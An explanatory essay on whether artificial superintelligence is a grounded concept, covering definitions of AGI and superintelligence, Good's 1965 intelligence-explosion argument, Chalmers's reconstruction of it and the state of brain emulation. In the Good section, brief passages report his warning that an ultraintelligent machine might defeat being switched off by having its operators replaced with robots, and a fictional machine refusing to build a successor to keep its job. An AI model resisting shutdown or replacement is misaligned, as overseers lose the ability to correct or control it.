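# Artificial General Intelligence and Artificial Superintelligence: Whether Superintelligence Is a Grounded Concept or Speculation

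## What the two terms mean and what it would take to ground them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system about as capable as humans across most intellectual tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means one far more capable than the best humans in practically every intellectual field. Some people hold that only AGI is a grounded concept, because the human brain is a working example that engineers might copy, while there is no known example of anything far more intelligent. Others answer that whatever supports AGI also supports superintelligence, because there is no reason to treat human intelligence as the upper limit.

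Both terms contrast with narrow AI, which is competent in one field or a few. A chess program, for example, can beat every living player but cannot translate a letter. A superintelligence would need a similar lead over humans in nearly every field.

### Where the terms came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about arms races. He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and can take the place of human intelligence in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations, from managing a mine to planning a battle. Such systems did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain.

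In the first text to use the term AGI, Gubrud also doubted that machines would stop at the human level. A computer that could reason as well as a person would also work without getting tired, have calculators and databases directly attached, and could be copied without twenty years of schooling for each copy. "Merely to reproduce human intelligence is thus probably to surpass human capability", he wrote.

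The term spread separately from Gubrud's paper. Around 2002, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his co-editor Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel (2011) recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he asked friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only years later. He had rejected "strong AI" partly because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed an insulting name for a chess machine as good as Deep Blue, and partly because philosophers already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines have minds. He was not entirely happy with "general" either, because every real intelligence is better at some kinds of problems than others.

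Goertzel later organised a workshop in 2006 and a regular conference from 2008. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, he said the workshop had shown him how many researchers had ambitions of this kind but kept quiet about them for fear of their reputations. This history is relevant when someone contrasts respectable AGI with speculative superintelligence, because not long ago many researchers thought AGI disreputable too, even though the human brain was as good an example of general intelligence then as it is now.

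The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "superintelligence" its standard definition, though the mathematician I. J. Good had described an "ultraintelligent machine" in similar terms in 1965. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills and wisdom among these fields, as well as creative work in science. The intellect could be a digital computer, cultured brain tissue or something else, and it may or may not have experiences. The definition excludes companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but Bostrom did not count them as intellects, and in many fields they do much worse than one person. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

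In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom changed the wording to an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", replacing "the best human brains" with "humans". Most readers treat the two versions as equivalent, and Bostrom may have meant them to be, but if they are taken literally, a machine could meet one definition and not the other.

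### Compared with whom, and at what?

Suppose a hypothetical system works only through a keyboard and a screen, so it cannot do physical work. In every kind of desk work, from tax law to organic chemistry, it does better than 95% of the people who do that work for a living and worse than the other 5%.

The median adult knows almost no tax law or organic chemistry, so the system is far ahead of that adult in a great many intellectual fields. Someone who reads "humans" in the 2014 definition as "typical humans" could therefore call it a superintelligence. But it does not surpass the best specialist in any field, so by that standard it is a strong candidate for AGI and plainly not a superintelligence in the 1998 sense. All of humanity is a harder standard still, because thousands of specialists can design a jet airliner by dividing the work between them, and some of them are better than the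 system at their part of it. A review of Bostrom's book on the website Fourmilab distinguishes these standards. The reviewer expects machines more intelligent than any human who has ever lived, and treats superiority over human society as a whole as a further step. Researchers at Google DeepMind later tried to make the human comparison exact by using percentiles.

No human being is in the top 5% of both tax lawyers and organic chemists, let alone of every other desk profession. The imagined system would not outperform the best specialists in any field, but it would have more breadth than anyone who has ever lived. Human brains prove that each of these skills is possible separately, but not that one brain can have them all. Even a fairly modest version of AGI therefore goes somewhat beyond what the argument from the brain can support.

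The range of tasks matters as much as the people. Brookings' *How close are we to AI that surpasses human intelligence?* lists the ten most common US jobs on the recruitment site Indeed in March 2023, including cashier, janitor, construction worker and bartender, and notes that most require manual dexterity. The imagined system fails at nearly all of these jobs. That counts against calling it "general" only if the term covers whatever people do for a living, rather than just intellectual tasks.

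### A definition that falls between the two

The most influential company definition of AGI is in the charter that OpenAI adopted in 2018: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Set out beside the others, it looks like this:

| Definition | Compared with | Margin | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, Gubrud, 1997 | the human brain | rivals or surpasses | any phase of industrial or military operations that needs human intelligence |
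| Superintelligence, Bostrom, 1998 | the best human brains | much smarter | practically every field |
| Superintelligence, Bostrom, 2014 | humans | greatly exceeds | virtually all domains of interest |
| AGI, OpenAI, 2018 | humans | outperforms | most economically valuable work |

AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it falls between AGI in the usual sense and superintelligence. A system that outperforms humans at most valuable work has passed parity with them, so it is more than AGI in the usual sense. It is less than a superintelligence because "most" falls short of "practically every", and the charter doesn't specify how much better than humans the system must be.

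This is a problem for both sides of the dispute. The brain is an example of something that performs as well as a human, but it takes a further argument to show that a machine could outperform humans. Someone who thinks AGI is grounded because brains exist therefore cannot simply adopt the charter's definition. However, meeting that definition is not necessarily a large step towards superintelligence. A machine that processes invoices exactly as well as a clerk, in a tenth of the time, outperforms the clerk without being any smarter. The difficulty may lie in the word "much" in Bostrom's definition, particularly for tasks where the best human performance is already close to the best possible.

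Usage has been loose since then. A later OpenAI page, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, kept the charter's mission sentence but changed the definition of AGI to "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", dropping the words "most" and "work". *Our principles* (Altman, April 2026), by the company's chief executive, uses both "AGI" and "superintelligence" without defining either. An article from Marine Corps University, *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, treats the two terms as synonyms and defines AGI much as Bostrom defined superintelligence in 2014. An IBM explainer, *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* (Bergmann and Downie, 2024), reports that academics don't agree on what would qualify as AGI. A US bill and a presidential order now use the word "superintelligence" too, so it is safer to check a writer's definition than to rely on the label.

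### Three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom's 2014 book also separates three ways in which an intellect could exceed ours. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises them.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. If a competent patent lawyer's mind ran a thousand times faster, it would do a year of thinking in under nine hours. In a 1998 paper, Bostrom calls this "weak superintelligence" and explains how faster hardware could produce it. Once a machine thinks at the human level, each doubling of processor speed doubles the speed of its thinking, even if nobody improves the software.

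A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. Ten thousand software engineers who each check a different part of a program could finish in an afternoon what would take one of them about twenty years, because the job splits into parts. The guide gives the example of searching the internet for one fact, a job that hardly splits at all. Ten people find the fact only a little sooner than one person would, while a person running at ten times the speed finds it in a tenth of the time. The threshold for collective superintelligence is also far above a large team, and today's companies do not meet it. *Collective superintelligence*, an encyclopedia entry by Leo and Pablo on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives Bostrom's condition as performance that "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system" across many very general domains.

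A quality superintelligence would think in a qualitatively better way than humans do. A chimpanzee cannot follow a proof in geometry, even with more time or the help of other chimpanzees. The gap between a quality superintelligence and human mathematicians would be roughly like the gap between those mathematicians and the chimpanzee.

The case for superintelligence is stronger for the speed and collective forms than for the quality form. Given a human-level machine, the speed form needs faster hardware, and the collective form needs more copies and some way of organising them. Electronic components switch millions of times faster than neurons, which supports the speed form, though a mind that needs enormous numbers of them could still be slow. The quality form has no similarly direct route. The gap between chimpanzees and humans is evidence that intelligence differs in kind below our level,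 but it doesn't show how far such differences continue above us.

Bostrom replies that the three forms differ in what they can do directly but could eventually do the same things, because each could be used to build the others. On this view, a million fast researchers would work out how to make a better kind of mind. Readers of the guide argued over this in the comments. One claimed that significant advances per scientist had fallen by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, so adding minds achieves very little. Others answered that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. Neither side had data that could separate the two explanations. The dispute matters because, if one form can't be used to build the others, the argument from a human-level machine may show only that we could get a great many fast thinkers of ordinary ability.

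### Four questions

To ask whether superintelligence is "grounded" is to ask several things at once, and different evidence bears on each:

- **Definition.** Could we recognise a superintelligence? This takes a stated comparison group, margin and range of tasks, and some test that a system can fail.
- **Possibility.** Can one exist? An actual instance, an existence proof, settles the matter. Failing that, the case has to rest on known science.
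- **Route.** Is there a way to it from present systems? Here one wants a sequence of steps, with people already taking the early ones and some reason to think the later ones will work.
- **Timing.** Is it near? Only measured rates of progress and forecasts bear on this.

An existence proof is helpful but not necessary. Enrico Fermi's team started the first artificial nuclear reactor in 1942, thirty years before anyone discovered that a natural one had once run in a uranium deposit in Gabon. The team had no example to copy, but measurements of how uranium behaves were enough. The absence of a known superintelligence is therefore a gap in the evidence, but a weak argument that one cannot exist.

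A "no" to one question generally leaves the others open, except that if superintelligence is impossible, there is no route to it and no date for it. There may be a route to superintelligence even if it is far off, and it may be possible even if nobody knows a route. A vague definition does not rule it out either, because a machine that beat the best specialists by a wide margin in every field would satisfy every definition in the table.

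Bostrom's own forecasts show how someone can doubt that superintelligence will arrive soon and still argue that it can be built. In 1998 he estimated that supercomputers might match the raw processing power of the brain as early as 2004, and made a "wild guess" that neuroscientists would know enough about the brain's basic principles in about fifteen years. By 2005 a supercomputer had passed his lower estimate of the brain's power, but he noted in a postscript that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. In 2008 he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at under 50%, but he did not withdraw his argument that it could be built. He had similarly argued that the stagnation of AI in the 1970s and 1980s showed that the work was harder than the pioneers had thought, but not that it was impossible.

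The word "speculative" is ambiguous in the same way. A perfect city is speculative because nobody can say what would count as one. A perpetual motion machine is well defined but physically impossible. No law of physics forbids a crewed voyage to another star, but nobody has a workable plan for one. Engineers are trying to build a commercial fusion power station but have not finished one. People who call superintelligence speculative may mean any of these things, and evidence against one meaning often has no bearing on the others. The argument from the brain bears mainly on possibility. It provides no test for AGI and no date, and the only route it suggests is copying the brain, so anyone who calls AGI grounded and superintelligence speculative has to say on which of the four questions the two differ.

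## Good's ultraintelligent machine of 1965

The paper that founded the study of superintelligence has the word "speculations" in its title. Its author was the British mathematician Irving John Good (1916–2009), who worked on German ciphers at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. For part of that time he was the main statistician on Alan Turing's team (Banks, 1996). After the war he went with Turing to Manchester to work on computing, and soon rejoined British intelligence, according to Virginia Tech's *In Memoriam* (2009). In his spare time he developed Bayesian statistics, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief that change with new evidence.

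### What Good claimed

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is nearly the same but allows a few exceptions, so a machine that excelled at everything except writing jokes could meet it while failing Good's.

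The paper opens, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good barely argues for this. A few pages later he writes that such a machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and might solve social problems as well as create them, but he also mentions that humans might become redundant. An economist had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100 billion to the world. Good suggests that an ultraintelligent machine would be worth a million times as much, but says he is uncertain whether that value would be positive or negative.

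His best-known claim is that the machine could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion" and making the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make". Writers often end the quotation there, but Good added a condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The condition applies only to the claim about the last invention, since an explosion could also happen with a machine that obeys nobody. Good also relied on the machine to provide the method of control, and he later became more worried about this. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early writing on the dangers of AI, lukeprog (2012) quotes Good's 1970 warning that switching off the power might not work, because the machine could recommend its own operators and later replace them with robots.

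Good also made a forecast. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

Parts of the argument were older than the paper. In a BBC radio talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) said that once machine thinking had started, it would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers". Two years earlier, the mathematician John von Neumann had described automata that build other automata more complex than themselves, a process he thought could become "explosive" above a critical size. Both ideas are in a lecture that Good gave at IBM in December 1958. In the printed version, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) argued that a good enough machine, costing perhaps $100 million, could start work on a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. He suspected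 that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near some critical size. If so, very little time would pass between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones.

### A theory of the brain

Most of the 1965 paper is not about ultraintelligence. Good believed that designers would need to understand the human brain, human thought, or both before they could build an ultraintelligent machine, so his longest section is about how a brain might recall words.

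Good started from the psychologist Donald Hebb's 1949 theory that neurons work in large groups, or cell assemblies. The neurons in an assembly keep one another active for about half a second and largely suppress rival assemblies during that time. Very roughly, one assembly corresponds to one word or idea. Good added subassemblies, which are smaller and more densely connected groups inside an assembly. When the assembly tires and breaks up, some of its subassemblies stay active, typically for about ten seconds. This fading trace of recent thoughts helps determine which assembly becomes active next.

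Good's example is the mathematician A. C. Aitken, who could recite several hundred digits of pi. Suppose Aitken's brain has one assembly for each of the ten digits. The assembly for 6 cannot trigger the right next digit by itself, because different digits follow 6 in different places. The last six digits would be enough, as long as no run of six occurs twice in the part he has memorised. For instance, 5 follows 415926. If the subassemblies of each digit fade one by one, those still active show which digits he has just recited and in what order, which is all his brain needs to select the next one.

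The theory had some support in the science of the day. Good could cite anatomical counts of neurons (about five billion in the human cortex) and the surgeon Wilder Penfield's finding that electrically stimulating a small area of cortex could stop a patient recalling part of his vocabulary. But Good acknowledged that a great deal was guesswork. He estimated that one word involves about a thirtieth of the neurons in the cortex and called this "not much better than a guess". He did not know which features of the cortex matter for intelligence, so he could not say which ones an engineer should copy. He offered no blueprint, and he described his conclusions as primarily his own opinions.

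There was even less evidence from engineering. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt hoped to use the perceptron, the best-known artificial neural network of the time, to build a machine that could form new concepts. In his 1958 lecture, Good reported that Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems about it. Good also knew of no proper report of the experiments, only a rumour that a perceptron could tell squares from circles.

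Good nevertheless expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". It would learn the meanings of words through reward and punishment, much as a child does, so its designers would not have to solve every problem about meaning beforehand. This account of the route to AGI has held up fairly well. Good was right about the general approach, since today's leading AI systems are large neural networks that learn language from examples and feedback. He was wrong about much of the detail, since their designers do not use subassemblies or the miniature radio transmitters he proposed for connecting artificial neurons.

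"Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" offers little explanation of how a machine would get from human ability to something far beyond it. B. V. Bowden, a British computer scientist, had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if someone could build such a machine, it seemed "fairly probable" that one costing twice as much would be ultraintelligent, but he did not explain where the factor of two came from.

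Good listed several advantages that a machine would have. Its components might run about a million times faster than neurons. It could record all its experiences on film, so that it never forgot them, and pass calculations to an attached computer. These are mostly gains in speed and memory, but Good also suggested a way that a machine's thinking might be better in kind. In his theory, the complexity of a concept depends on how long a chain of assemblies the brain can sustain, and the human limit is about twenty assemblies, or ten seconds. A machine might sustain a somewhat longer chain and so grasp more complex concepts, although Good expected that, for a machine of a given cost, lengthening the chain would eventually stop helping.

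The paper comes closest to an existence proof of ultraintelligence in an aside about whales. Good cites an estimate that whales have about three times as many neurons as humans, and remarks that perhaps some of them are ultraintelligent. Nothing else in the paper supports this, and neuron count is poor evidence of intelligence.

### The explosion argument step by step

Good gives the argument for an explosion in two sentences. It has more steps than that:

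1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine is a far better designer of machines than any human.
4. So it can design a machine better than itself.
5. Each new machine can do the same, and the gains stay large enough to amount to an explosion.
6. So machines leave human intelligence far behind.

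An extract on Gizmodo calls this "a simple and elegant proof", but it is a proof only as far as step 3, which follows from Good's definition. He defined the machine as better than us at everything, which includes designing machines. Similarly, an unbeatable chess player would by definition never lose to the world champion, but that doesn't show whether such a player could exist.

The conclusion that human intelligence would be left far behind also follows from the definition. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human from the start, so an intelligence explosion would only widen the gap. The argument assumes that such a machine exists, so it gives doubters no reason to think one is possible.

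Step 4 depends on the unstated argument that, since humans designed the first machine, a better designer than humans could design a better machine. But Good compares his machine with individuals, while thousands of people would probably have helped design it. A machine might be a better designer than every engineer at a company and still not design as well as the engineers do together. Many copies of the machine might match the company if they could divide the work as well as the engineers do, but Good doesn't discuss this.

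The explosion has to come from step 5, which the definition doesn't cover. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers shows how this step could fail with an example in which a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. If the gains keep halving, the machines never get more than about 21% above their starting point. If each gain is 10% instead, intelligence passes a hundred times its starting level in the forty-ninth generation. Both cases fit Good's premise that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, but only the second is an explosion.

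### From AI to AI+ to AI++

Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that it no longer starts with an ultraintelligent machine. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argues:

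1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Every line also includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest, that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems.

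Chalmers bases his claim that there will be AI partly on the possibility of emulating a brain and partly on evolution. He argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. He admits that an opponent could attribute evolution's success to enormous luck or to a history too complex to repeat. Both arguments start from the human brain, and neither supports AI beyond the human level.

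To get from AI to AI+, Chalmers says we need an extendible method, meaning a way of creating intelligent systems that can easily be improved to create more intelligent ones. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but it is not obviously extendible, because improving the act of conception does not produce more gifted babies. Copying a brain has the same drawback, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy is no more intelligent. Machine learning is probably extendible, because engineers who reached human level by training a system could improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

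This distinction matters to anyone who accepts AGI because the brain exists but rejects superintelligence. If the only way to build AGI were to copy a brain, that position would be reasonable, since the method might stop at the human level. If machine learning can produce AGI, the position is much harder to defend, because one would have to explain why the method stops working at about the human level. Chalmers finds it unlikely that evolution has recently reached the upper limit of intelligence, or that our ability to create intelligence runs out exactly at the human level. He also expects that emulated brains, even if no cleverer than the originals, would help researchers find an extendible method, because they could run on faster hardware or work in large groups.

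Chalmers says that extending the method yields AI+ by definition, but his definition guarantees only a more intelligent system. He sets the threshold for AI at the average human and the threshold for AI+ above the most intelligent human. A method could therefore be easy to improve for a while, produce systems as able as a good graduate student, and then stall before reaching AI+.

Chalmers's argument for the step from AI+ to AI++ is essentially Good's, but it makes explicit what Chalmers calls its most crucial assumption. This is the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose that humans can build a system with δ times their own intelligence, where δ is greater than 1. By the thesis, that system can build one at least δ times as intelligent as anything humans could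 build, and so at least δ² times as intelligent as humans. After *n* generations, the systems are at least δⁿ times as intelligent as humans, and this figure grows without limit. The thesis therefore rules out, by assumption, the case in which the gains keep halving.

In defence of the thesis, Chalmers points out that small differences between people can make a large difference to what they design. Turing designed a computer, while an average person designs nothing of importance. This is weak evidence, because it is one comparison within the human range and Turing built on the work of many other mathematicians and engineers. Measurements of how much progress additional research effort produces would be more relevant. But for Chalmers's argument to work, the thesis only has to hold for one type of system, and for enough generations to reach AI++.

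The argument also assumes that intelligence is a single quantity on which humans, mice and machines can be ranked. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk, complained on the website of IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The 2010 paper gives the thresholds above, but no way to measure how much more intelligent a person is than a mouse. Chalmers notes that for any scale on which the argument works, there is almost certainly another, such as a logarithmic one, on which it fails. He therefore restricts the argument to scales that agree reasonably well with our intuitions about intelligence.

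Chalmers also offers a version that does not require general intelligence. It requires only a self-improving ability, such as programming, where better programmers can create better programmers still. But programming ability might increase rapidly while scientific judgment and social skill hardly changed, and the result would not be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition or Good's. Chalmers accepts that it is an open question how closely such abilities go together. He adds that a very good programmer might build systems with abilities it lacks.

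Good thought motivation was a more likely obstacle than any of these. People might decide not to build such machines, or the machines might not want successors. He had come across the second possibility in a science fiction story about a machine that refused to design a better one because it did not want to lose its job. He did not think this was a serious problem, since the machine could improve itself gradually by adding new equipment.

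### The failed forecast

The twentieth century ended without an ultraintelligent machine. Good had made an even bolder forecast in 1958, when he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a date between about 1972 and 1988. His guess assumed that people would build one within a century, which he thought more likely than not.

The failure of the 1965 forecast is evidence about timing. It doesn't count against the explosion argument, which concerns what would happen if an ultraintelligent machine existed and gives no dates. No such machine existed by 2000, so nobody had been able to test the argument. The failure also doesn't show that such a machine is impossible, because the forecast also depended on guesses about hardware, funding and theory. For example, Good was sure that large computers would reach a billion pulses per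 second by 1980, but commercial processors first ran at that speed in 2000.

Good also predicted only that the machine was more likely than not to arrive. Someone who gives events a 60% chance should expect four in ten of them not to happen, so one miss is weak evidence even about Good's judgment, though a long run of misses is stronger evidence. Chalmers observes that pioneers of one method after another have made optimistic predictions about AI and been disappointed, and concludes that we should significantly revise our prior beliefs. In 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, extrapolated hardware trends to predict an intelligence explosion by 2021. He later disowned that extrapolation. Chalmers thought software was the bigger bottleneck. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but still put its chance of arriving before 2100 at somewhat over one-half.

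Good's failed prediction also gives no reason to treat superintelligence as more speculative than AGI, because he expected both at nearly the same time and nobody had built either by 2000. He thought a machine of ordinary human ability would cost about half as much as an ultraintelligent one, so he didn't expect a long gap between them.

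## Copying the human brain

Tanya de Villiers-Botha, a philosopher at Stellenbosch University, thinks AGI is possible in principle, but that nobody has good reason to be confident that superintelligence is possible. She argues this in *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025), a chapter in a collection on AI ethics. The chapter opposes the idea that we should speed up AI development now, whatever it does to the climate, because a superintelligence would later repair the damage.

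### The argument that only AGI is grounded

In a pre-peer-review draft of the chapter, de Villiers-Botha writes that AGI would be expensive and require remarkable feats of engineering, but seems possible in principle. She doesn't spell out why. The natural reason is that brains already do what an AGI would have to do, and she comes close to saying this when she discusses how to build one. Nobody has a complete theory of how the brain produces human abilities, so the best way to get a reliably human-like AGI might be to build a replica of the brain. A close enough replica should do whatever the brain does, though she doesn't specify how close it would have to be. An exact copy is far beyond present technology, and she expects that even a working simplified copy would be beyond it.

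A perfect copy of a brain is only as intelligent as the original, so even once we had made one, she writes, "the question of how we get to SI would still remain" (SI means superintelligence). She finds the same gap between AGI and superintelligence in other proposed routes, such as machine learning and artificial evolution, and notes that sceptics dispute the intelligence explosion that might close it. AGI therefore has a working example and, in outline, a method that needs no theory of intelligence, while superintelligence has neither.

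The draft is less consistent about superintelligence than its conclusion suggests. Many of its doubts concern a "maximally intelligent" system, which would have the greatest possible ability of every kind. De Villiers-Botha objects that nobody knows how to build one and that its calculations might take too long to help with climate change. But she also discusses a more limited system, better than humans at whatever is relevant to human problems, and calls it "more achievable". Bostrom's definition requires only something like the limited system. Doubts about a maximal intelligence don't count against his definition, because a system can be more intelligent than humans without being as intelligent as possible.

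### How emulation would work

Whole brain emulation means running a model of a particular brain on a computer in enough detail to reproduce what that brain does. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom wrote a roadmap for it in 2008, when the idea was largely theoretical. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, reviewed the progress since then. The work has five stages:

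1. Researchers record the activity of as many neurons as they can while the animal is alive.
2. After its death they preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. This destroys the brain.
3. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice and finds the synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. People correct its mistakes. The result is a wiring diagram, or connectome.
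4. Modellers write equations for how each neuron and synapse responds, and use the recordings from the living animal to set the values.
5. A computer runs the model, ideally with simulated senses and a simulated body, and researchers compare its behaviour with the animal's.

Sandberg and Bostrom also distinguished a simulation, which produces the same outputs as the original by any means, from an emulation, which produces them through the same internal processes. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate her style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood holiday that she never wrote about, it will probably make one up. An emulation of her brain would either have the memory or report that it had none. Max Schons, who led the project, says in the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human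 brain simulation* that large language models are in a sense brain simulators.

The argument that copying a human brain would produce AGI requires an emulation, because it assumes that a machine that works like a brain will have a brain's abilities, including ones nobody thought to test. A simulation that matches a person on every test so far could still fail the next one.

### From a wiring diagram to a working model

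Neuroscientists have complete wiring diagrams only for small animals:

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring diagram | Models so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | about 300 | complete, first in 1986 | crawling and simple responses |
| Adult fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | complete brain, 2024 | feeding and grooming circuits, steering by smell |
| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimetre of cortex, 2025 | pieces of cortex, with much of the wiring inferred |
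| Human | about 86 billion | one cubic millimetre of cortex, mostly unchecked | feasibility tests with simplified neurons |

The roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons by the usual count, is the best evidence that a wiring diagram is not an emulation. Its first diagram took fifteen years. The team traced neurons by hand on printed photographs because their computer, which had 64 kilobytes of memory, was not powerful enough. Four decades later, nobody has a faithful emulation of the worm. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that started in 2011, has a simulated worm that crawls, but unlike a real worm, it does not yet follow chemical trails, seek out a comfortable temperature or learn.

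Part of the trouble is that neurons also communicate outside the connections in the diagram. In 2023 a team stimulated neurons in the worm's head with light and measured how the signals spread between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took different paths from those predicted from the anatomy, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses.

Work on the fruit fly shows how much wiring alone can do. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer et al., 2026) describes a network of 172,433 simulated neurons built from the wiring of one female fly. Each neuron adds up the signals it receives, gradually loses charge, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The researchers took all the settings from an earlier model and did no training. They used two fixed rules to connect the network to a simulated body.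 One turned smells and approaching objects into activity in the sensory neurons, and the other turned activity in the leg neurons into steps.

They then released twenty simulated flies in nine arenas with 32 sources of odour hidden behind walls. The flies reached 95% of the sources. When the researchers shuffled the wiring, keeping each neuron's number of connections but changing its partners, the flies reached 18%. When the researchers replayed the original leg commands with the senses switched off, the flies reached 2%. So the fly's actual wiring supports at least one useful behaviour without anyone training the network to do it.

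Minnick and colleagues also tested the same network on fifteen pathways whose function biologists already knew, and only seven met all the criteria the researchers had set beforehand. In a living fly, the signal for an emergency take-off crosses an electrical junction. The diagram lacks that junction, so the simulated signal did not reach its motor neuron until the researchers added a connection by hand. A steering neuron turned the simulated fly in the opposite direction from a real one. Any odour activated 68% of the cells that the fly uses to tell odours apart, compared with 5 to 10% in a real fly. To get a realistic figure, the researchers had to reduce one class of connections to 15% of its original strength.

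Other groups have met similar limits. *The cyborg fly* (2026) describes a simulated fly that keeps its reflexes in an engineered body but needs artificial substitutes for coordination. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) uses the fly's wiring as the architecture of a controller for a simulated body. Such a controller can learn to walk, but learning can make up for missing biology, so its success is weaker evidence that the model works as a fly does.

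Mapping a whole mammal brain is a much larger task. The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, about 0.2% of the mouse's brain, contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The human sample is less than a millionth of a brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. According to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*, the Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023 that photographing a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and that correcting the software's mistakes would cost another $7–21 billion.

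The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm wiring diagram to about $100 for recent work on young zebrafish. Mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion at $100 each, or $86 billion at the one dollar each that *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* projects for around 2030.

No team has recorded even 90% of an animal's neurons at once while telling each neuron apart. The closest recordings cover about 80% of the brain in young zebrafish and half the neurons in the worm. Physical limits make a full recording of a mammal's brain unlikely for the foreseeable future, even with more funding. Anyone emulating a human brain would therefore have to infer how most of its neurons behave from their shape and chemistry, and nobody has shown that this works.

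According to the summary, emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within a decade for a few hundred million dollars. For humans, it describes a possible coalition on the scale of CERN, about a decade or more from now. Fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation today. Unlike in 1965, there is a sequence of steps to follow, and people are taking the early ones. But if AGI arrives soon, it will almost certainly not come from copying a brain.

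### Whether anyone could copy a brain at all

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023) that nobody ever will. The computer scientist William Rapaport, who works at the same university as Smith, sets out their argument and answers it. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023) he gives it roughly this structure:

1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software.
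2. An emulation needs a mathematical model that can predict what the brain will do.
3. The brain is a complex system, and no mathematical model can predict a complex system well enough.
4. So AGI is impossible, and therefore superintelligence is too.

A system is complex in this sense if its behaviour depends on a long history and averaging over it loses essential information. Landgrebe and Smith count turbulent water as one of the simplest examples. If their argument works, it rules out both AGI and superintelligence, so it cannot support someone who accepts AGI but rejects superintelligence.

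Rapaport attacks the third step by separating two meanings of "cannot". It could mean that no mathematical method known today can model the brain, or that no possible method could. Landgrebe and Smith need the second claim, but most of their evidence supports the first. They write of "existing" and "available" mathematics, and concede that mathematicians will discover new types of model. They add that a suitable one would take a greater advance than the invention of calculus, and that leading physicists have ruled this out. Rapaport replies that hunter-gatherers couldn't have imagined calculus either. Landgrebe and Smith offer no proof of impossibility like Turing's, which showed that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

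They also compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. Pennachin and Goertzel had rejected that comparison in 2007, arguing that well-established laws of physics rule out perpetual motion while nothing in known science rules out AGI.

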